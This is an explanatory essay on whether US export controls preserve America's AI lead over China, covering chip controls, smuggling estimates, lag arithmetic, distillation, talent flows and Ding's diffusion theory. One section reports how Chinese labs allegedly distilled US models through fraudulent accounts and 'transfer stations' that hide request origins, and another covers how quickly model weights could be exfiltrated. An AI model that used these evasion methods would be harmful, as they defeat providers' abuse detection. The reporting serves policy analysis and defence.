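The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence mainly by setting technical limits. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

The October 2022 export controls restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions with slower data exchange but almost the same processing power, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the exemption for chips with slow data exchange and tightened the limits on processing power.

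Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought almost 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures arithmetic power. But when a chip runs a model for users, it spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for this work.

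BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales, and the administration relented in July. By then Beijing had its own doubts and restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 Washington opened the way for sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS would now consider licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Nvidia, which stood to gain the sales, had lobbied for looser rules. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were still unresolved, and in April Epoch was unsure how much the decision would add to legal shipments.

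### Huawei and the memory shortage

Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers have acquired 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the better 910C, which together equal about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and smaller Chinese designers supplied the equivalent of about 200,000 more. The practical performance of all these chips is much less certain than their number.

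Huawei has trouble making more processors because the United States and its allies restrict what Chinese factories can buy. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, can't get the most advanced lithography machines. The Council on Foreign Relations describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which Taiwan's TSMC first mass-produced in 2018.

Memory is the other constraint. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without it, even a fast processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT is trying to produce it. Until CXMT can make enough, Chinese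 factories may well produce more processors than they can equip with memory.

Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, with output rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. It still projected that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent over that period, because Nvidia was growing faster. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

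### Smuggled chips

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company outside China and send them on through middlemen. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines to fool inspectors.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of the compute physically in China. Epoch estimated the figure from both the supplying and the receiving end of the trade.

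To estimate smuggling to China from the export side, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which described about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter. Epoch ran the calculation many times with different random values, and the median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

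Epoch also made an estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and reached a median of about 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines this one with the export-side estimate, which gets more weight.

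The lower end of the range is fairly solid, but two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the diversions in Epoch's list. In one, prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other rests on a Bloomberg investigation of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. Those chips would amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, but they may not all be in China. The evidence for the detection rate is weaker still, because Epoch derived the rate partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

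Other estimates of smuggling are close to Epoch's, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates share data and methods. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method for its count of dealers.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only the route through Malaysia, so a total of several hundred thousand is believable.

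Small buyers are easier to document than large ones. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. A few dozen chips are enough for useful work in a university laboratory, but too few to train a frontier model.

### Rented chips and the rules of November 2026

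Chinese companies can rent chips in data centers outside China. Many of these chips are newer and faster than any they can legally import. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has worked with Oracle on a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia. That cluster is the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute.

Distance seems to be less of an obstacle to Chinese companies using these chips for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts they can do so because data takes time to travel, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and the training text has to cross the sea only once. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

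American export controls long did not cover rented computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because customers received no hardware, software or technology. The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

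Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, whether in one data centre or several linked ones. Under the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations on 750 H100s would take more than ten years. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts for experiments or for serving customers, and could try to get around the limit by spreading their work among unconnected suppliers.

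The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. ByteDance and Alibaba may benefit considerably, and inspectors may find it hard to tell how a rented chip is being used. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. However, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents, if the supplier reports the shipments.

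The rule may face a court challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to regulate such access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS has now acted without it. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response.

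### Whether the controls protect the lead

Export controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that they pay about 60 per cent more for it than they would without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together these figures imply that Chinese companies got less than a sixth as much computing power, mostly because they spent less. But the effects of higher prices and lower spending are hard to separate, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants will spend less on chips. Chan told Congress that Chinese labs suffer from both export controls and a lack of capital.

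RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls can slow China's whole AI industry more easily than they can stop any particular training run. Since then, Chinese companies have kept producing excellent models while their share of the world's compute has fallen, which fits this argument. There is also some direct evidence that compute shortages delay Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai postponed releases in November 2026 after losing access to rented chips, although this is one report about one company.

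The main argument against the controls is that they create customers for Huawei. Nvidia's chips are better, and most AI developers already know its software, CUDA, so few Chinese companies would have chosen to switch without the controls. Now DeepSeek is rewriting its software for Huawei's chips, and once other developers do the same, Nvidia may never win them back. Beijing restricted Nvidia's H20 in 2025, just after Washington had allowed sales again, which suggests that Beijing already cared more about protecting the market for Chinese chips than about getting American ones quickly.

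China wanted to make its own advanced chips even before the first broad export controls in 2022. Its 2017 plan listed them among the country's weaknesses. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers more sales to fund it, but nobody can say how fast they would have grown without the controls.

The argument that export controls push China toward self-sufficiency is much stronger against restricting chips than against restricting the machines and memory needed to make them. Banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but banning lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory keeps Huawei from making enough chips for them all. So far the second effect has been larger, since Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in total output even though it has the Chinese market largely to itself. Epoch also estimates that China remains 2.7 times as exposed as the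 United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. This could change in the 2030s if China learns to make both the machines and the memory, because the United States would then have lost both the Chinese market and most of its leverage.

### What ten times the compute is worth

Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower, and better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year. A follower that relies on efficiency alone reaches the leader's present level when its algorithms are ten times as efficient as today's:

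*t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

The leader will have advanced further by then, so 15 months is how far behind the follower is, not how long it will take to catch up.

This figure assumes that compute and efficiency are interchangeable, so that a tenfold improvement in either has the same effect. It also assumes that the follower gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does but gets no more chips, and that the ten-to-one ratio applies to the compute that produces the best models.

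The sixfold rate comes from Epoch AI's statistical analysis of benchmark scores, which separates the effects of better software and more training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. At a threefold rate, the lag would be 25 months, even further from the seven months that Epoch and others observe.

The discrepancy shrinks if the follower's supply of chips grows too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If both countries' stocks grow at that rate and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag falls to about 10 months.

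| Leader's advantage in compute | Algorithms alone, 3× a year | Algorithms alone, 6× a year | Algorithms 6× and chips 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 30 months | 19 months | 12 months |

IFP used a different method, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, and found that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, close to the last figure in the table. ChinaTalk reports that IFP thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation. This may be right, but the table's first row shows that an effective advantage of only fivefold would give a lead of seven months without any distillation. The advantage could be that small if American companies use a larger share of their chips to serve customers or divide them among more competing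 projects.

Kaplan's account suggests another reason the gap is small. He says that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. If so, the largest American clusters give less of an advantage in training than their size suggests. They are more useful for finding better algorithms, which spread through published papers, employees who change jobs and the example of working products.

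A follower that had to discover everything for itself would take much longer to make up for a shortage of chips. In Tadepalli's model, a company with equal staff but a tenth of the research compute progresses at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. Its algorithms would become 1.9 times as efficient each year, so it would need about three and a half years to make up for a tenfold shortage. The 15-month estimate therefore assumes that the follower learns a great deal from the leader.

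Some algorithms may also work less well for a follower with fewer chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. If the benefit rises steadily between those sizes, the method would make training about 3.1 times as efficient, instead of 4, for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. That difference would set the follower back by less than two months.

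Scarcity may have made Chinese engineers more inventive, and DeepSeek is famous for getting good results from limited hardware. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much of the small gap. Companies with more chips can test more ideas, and American companies can read what DeepSeek publishes.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what stricter enforcement could achieve. If Chinese companies lost all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, their total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would add about two months to the lag. Removing every smuggled chip as well would bring the added lag to a little over three months, though no rule can recover the chips already in China.

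## How a follower catches up

A company with a tenth of the leaders' chips would need years to catch up if it had to discover every algorithm itself. Chinese companies trail by months, so they must be learning a lot from the leaders, inventing a lot themselves, or both. American officials emphasize the learning, and in 2026 they began to call some of it theft.

### What a follower can skip

In the 1950s and 1960s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers to industry have an advantage because they can adopt what the leaders have tested without paying for the failures. But the savings are often modest. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65 per cent as much as inventing it and took about 70 per cent as long.

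In AI, a follower could save a larger share of the leader's costs, because companies spend so much on finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6 per cent of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A follower that already knew what worked could in theory skip all of that and need only a tenth of the compute, which is about what Chinese companies have.

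Followers still experiment a lot. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of research compute at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent when its video models are excluded, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the company skipped experiments. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how learning from a leader changes over time. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, so it weakens as the follower gets closer and stops when the follower draws level. In a simplified version, the leader advances at a steady speed and the follower's own research moves it at a fraction *s* of that speed. The lag then settles at

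lag = (1 − *s*) / δ

Gan's illustrative value for δ is about 0.106 a month. In Tadepalli's model of research compute, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute moves at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. Together these figures imply a lag of (1 − 0.35) / 0.106, or about six months. This matches the observed lag, but the match isn't independent evidence, because Gan chose δ partly to fit a six-month lag. The formula is more useful for estimating how a change would affect the lag.

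| Change | Lag settles at about |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Diffusion a quarter weaker | 8 months |
| Diffusion half as strong | 12 months |
| Follower's own research at 50 per cent of the leader's speed | 5 months |

If diffusion halved, the lag would grow slowly, from six months to only nine after a year. The formula could also explain why Chinese models have kept pace for so long without overtaking. As long as *s* is below 1, diffusion can hold the lag steady but can't remove it.

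### Papers, gossip and open models

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and any competent laboratory could then build one. Followers can also catch up with only a little information. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers had reasoning models within months, and some had used several times less compute. Once rivals know that an idea works, they can concentrate on it instead of spreading their effort across ideas that might fail.

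Leading American companies now publish less, which gives followers less to learn from, but information still spreads through their employees. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss technical secrets with friends at other companies. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he contrasts this with China, where laboratories openly build on one another's published work and new methods can spread faster.

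Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could offset a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. American companies also learn from Chinese papers.

Open-weight models give developers a trained model to build on, as well as ideas, so they don't have to start from an untrained one. China once depended on American models for this starting point. The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models in November 2023 with a system that used some of the technology in Meta's LLaMA. 01.AI's founder, Lee Kai-Fu, replied that the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data.

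American developers now build on Chinese open models more than Chinese developers build on American ones. Lambert writes that researchers who used to experiment on Llama now use Alibaba's Qwen by default. In March 2026, the American coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Washington could discourage American companies from publishing weights, but this would not deprive Chinese developers of much because those companies' best models are already closed.

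### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of questions or tasks and sends them to a stronger "teacher" model. The developer discards the bad answers and trains its own "student" model to predict the good ones, one token at a time. The student then usually goes through reinforcement learning.

In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on another model's answers is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

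A model can learn far more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answers. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model trained only on questions and answers scored 3.4 per cent on a test of school mathematics. After training on reasoning from three American models, it scored between 52 and 55 per cent. On a harder test of advanced problem-solving, the score rose only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16. The large gain on the first test helps to explain why American developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

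A student model's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation itself is legitimate and that leading laboratories use it on their own models. The White House made a similar accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

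On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber security, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. MiniMax reportedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

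The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had taken.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later updates to the DeepSeek models. They also listed GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct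 evidence that Beijing had directed the campaigns.

These problems don't clear the companies, since Anthropic can see its own traffic and the advisory describes the methods in detail. But the public evidence is better on whether Chinese companies distilled American models than on how much doing so helped them.

Reuters reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's progress, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*.

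The defence holds for the technique. Distillation is legal in itself, and Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI trained models on OpenAI's output, as Moon (2026) notes in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The defence is much weaker for the fake accounts and disguised requests, which break the terms of service whatever the customer does with the answers.

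### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation saves several-fold in compute, less than the tenfold Chinese companies would need. Distillation doesn't take an enormous amount of data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If distillation is equivalent to having three times the compute, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year as in the earlier calculation, it shortens the lag by ln 3 / ln 15 of a year, or about five months. A twofold saving would shorten it by about three months. Without distillation, a seven-month lag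 might therefore be ten to twelve months, close to the 13 months the Institute for Progress expected from the difference in compute alone.

Lambert thinks the effect is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that developers use a teacher model's answers mainly early on, to start a model reasoning in a new subject. They then filter data and run reinforcement learning, a long process that now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The most powerful model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories would not suffer greatly if they lost all access to American models.

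Informed people disagree about how much Claude Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3. The three agencies alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence, because it came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot did distil Claude, probably Fable in particular, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". In five weeks, Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 examples late in training, but could not have built the model around them.

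American companies could make distillation harder but probably couldn't stop it. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model to show that a large enough penalty deters distillation completely if the victim can detect it reliably. Transfer stations exist to prevent such detection, so the agencies recommended that companies share information about suspicious accounts and quietly give those accounts worse answers. SecureWorld notes that this could also degrade service for honest customers who use a model heavily. Keeping the best models private would work better, but companies would lose the sales that pay for their chips.

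### Where researchers train and work

A researcher who changes employers brings knowledge that never appears in a paper or a model's answers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Tencent, for example, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025 and made him its chief AI scientist.

China trains more top AI researchers than the United States, which has long employed more of them. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the education and employment of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth in 2022, 47 per cent had taken their first degrees in China and 18 per cent in the United States. American institutions employed 42 per cent of the group, down from 59 per cent in 2019, and Chinese institutions employed 28 per cent, up from 11 per cent.

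Most Chinese researchers who reach the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Money is one reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

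Stanford's AI Index reported in 2026 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in the last year alone. The decline began long before the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas in September 2025, but the fee is unlikely to help.

Washington has more control over the movement of researchers than over most of the other channels, but it may be using that control in a way that helps China. A Chinese researcher who never comes to the United States can't take American secrets home, but can work for a Chinese laboratory from the start. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any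 American experience. DeepSeek's success therefore owes more to Chinese universities than to returning emigrants.

### Theft

A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model itself and could close the gap in a day, while the other channels take months. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. It would fit on a single hard drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection could transfer it in a little over six hours.

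The best-documented case involved chips and software instead of weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers while setting up an AI company in China. Google's security researchers reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN.

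Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say how much theft has contributed. Stolen weights would lose value quickly, since the leader would have a better model within months. Stolen code and records of experiments could be more useful, because they would help with the next model as well.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND recommended in 2024 that companies reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies of their weights, letting fewer people access them and testing their defences against insiders. Limiting the speed of outgoing data would also help. At a hundredth of the speed above, copying the same model would take 26 days, giving security staff much more time to notice.

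### What Chinese laboratories have invented

A model's answers don't reveal how it manages its memory or how its developers trained it. Distillation therefore can't explain several of the best-known Chinese advances, which the companies have documented in detail.

In 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while generating text. A model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token and uses them to produce the next one. With the standard method, a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek V3 would store 32,768 numbers (2 × 128 × 128) per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress these into 576, about a 57th as many. That lets a chip handle longer texts or more users at once, which is especially valuable to a company short of high-bandwidth memory.

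The same year, DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Developers had usually trained a second model to estimate how well the first one should do on a task. DeepSeek dropped the second model and instead had the first one try each problem several times, then compared each score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 better than expected and each failure as 0.25 worse. Researchers around the world now use the method.

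Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, draws on both Chinese and American research. It uses DeepSeek's compressed attention, and its training method builds on Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and others published in 2024. Moonshot found that Muon became unstable in very large models, so it added a step that shrinks certain weights when they risk growing too large. It then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a serious disruption.

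These are important improvements to a technology whose foundations are mostly American. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and expects companies with more compute to keep making most of the big discoveries. That seems likely, since testing a new idea at scale takes many chips. But the laboratories behind these improvements do more than copy, since their American rivals study and use their methods.

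### Jet engines and software

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli make the best-known case that latecomers no longer have much of an advantage, at least in weapons. They compare two rising powers. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build battleships that matched Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets despite extensive espionage. The Gillis attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that its makers rely on experience spread across whole organisations, which spies cannot steal from a computer.

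The Gillis' favourite example was the jet engine. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) observed that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. They wrote in The Washington Post that errors of a tenth of a millimetre can ruin a part. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last tenth of the work took 40 per cent of the cost. The Gillis were right that imitation would be slow, but by 2021 China was flying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines in place of Russian ones.

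A trained AI model is much easier to copy than a jet engine. A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original, and the person running it doesn't need to understand how it was made. Algorithms are nearly as easy to copy, since a few pages can describe one and a good team can test it within weeks. Software also tolerates faults that would ground an aircraft. A model that fails one time in a hundred can still succeed commercially, so a follower can skip much of the expensive final work on reliability.

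Training a new frontier model falls in between. Developers need to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months and to judge which of hundreds of small choices will matter at full scale. Much of that skill comes from experience. But the teams are small compared with those in the aircraft industry, and a few good hires can bring much of that experience with them. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had a model near the frontier.

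The chip industry most closely resembles the fighter jets the Gillis studied. The most advanced lithography machines have more than 100,000 parts, and their Dutch maker, ASML, depends on specialised suppliers that took decades to perfect lenses, mirrors and lasers. Chinese engineers have known roughly how these machines work for years, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC still can't buy or build one good enough to match Taiwan's factories.

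## Turning better models into economic and military strength

A follower can match a leading AI model within months. But a model adds little to a country's strength until people use it, and wide use can take years. Factories have to reorganise their work. Armies have to connect the model to their data and weapons, then teach people when to rely on it. A country with the best model could therefore gain less from AI than a rival that uses a slightly older one more widely.

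### Jeffrey Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for this possibility in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Ding argues that a great power overtakes its rivals by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than they do, and that inventing it first matters much less. He disputes an older view that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries.

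Ding argues that some countries spread technology faster mainly because they train more ordinary engineers, which he calls "skill infrastructure". A few brilliant scientists may invent a technology, but ordinary engineers have to adapt it for use in places like shoe factories and railways.

Ding argues that Britain led the first Industrial Revolution because it mechanised many trades, not just cotton spinning. Its mechanics' institutes taught engineering to working men in evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Ding tests the older view against Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s and which many Americans expected to overtake the United States. But computers spread further through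 the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews by other scholars, who question parts of this history, and a reply from Ding. David Kang thinks Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy, and that it grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019 because it avoided economic reform. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is at about 65 per cent now. That is a good answer on population but not on reform, and the lack of reform could explain Japan's failure without any reference to computers.

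Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits take decades to appear, longer than politicians plan for. Because Ding's theory rests on so few historical cases, it is more convincing as a warning against counting inventions than as a way to predict which country will win.

Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI because China was behind in software engineering skills and in businesses' use of computing. People who expect China to win often stress how keen it is to adopt AI. Ding published the book before DeepSeek's R1 and before China's State Council launched its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though the government has not clearly defined what counts as use.

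### AI that does research

The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that AI may remove the delay on which the theory depends. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and workers had to learn new methods. A good enough AI model could do much of that redesigning and teaching. In their review of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case for this reason.

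A more radical version of the objection is that AI models, unlike electric motors, help build their own successors. If that sped up progress enough, the leading country could pull far ahead before most of its businesses had adopted AI.

*What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published on a website that treats AI as a "normal technology", argues that the historical pattern should hold unless something like self-improving AI breaks it. It also argues that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. This concedes a good deal to the objection, because both sides then agree that self-improvement would be the exception and disagree mainly about how likely it is.

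The objection is already strong for work that happens entirely on computers. In 2026 AI models proved famous mathematical conjectures and found weaknesses in encryption within months of becoming good enough, without anyone having to rebuild a factory first. The objection is much weaker where people have to build machines, run physical tests or get a regulator's permission. Ding's theory will therefore probably hold longer for manufacturing and most of the armed forces than for research and hacking.

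### An older model in more hands

Suppose two countries are alike except in their use of AI. In the first, a new model raises the output of each worker who uses it by 30 per cent, but only 20 per cent of workers use it. In the second, a model seven months older raises output by 20 per cent, and 45 per cent of workers use it.

First country: 0.20 × 30% = 6%

Second country: 0.45 × 20% = 9%

The second country gains 50 per cent more than the first, despite having the worse model. To match that gain, the first country would need either 30 per cent of its workers using AI or a model that raised the output of those who use it by 45 per cent. A seven-month lead would produce a model that good only if the usefulness of AI doubled about every six months, rather than every twelve as the example assumes.

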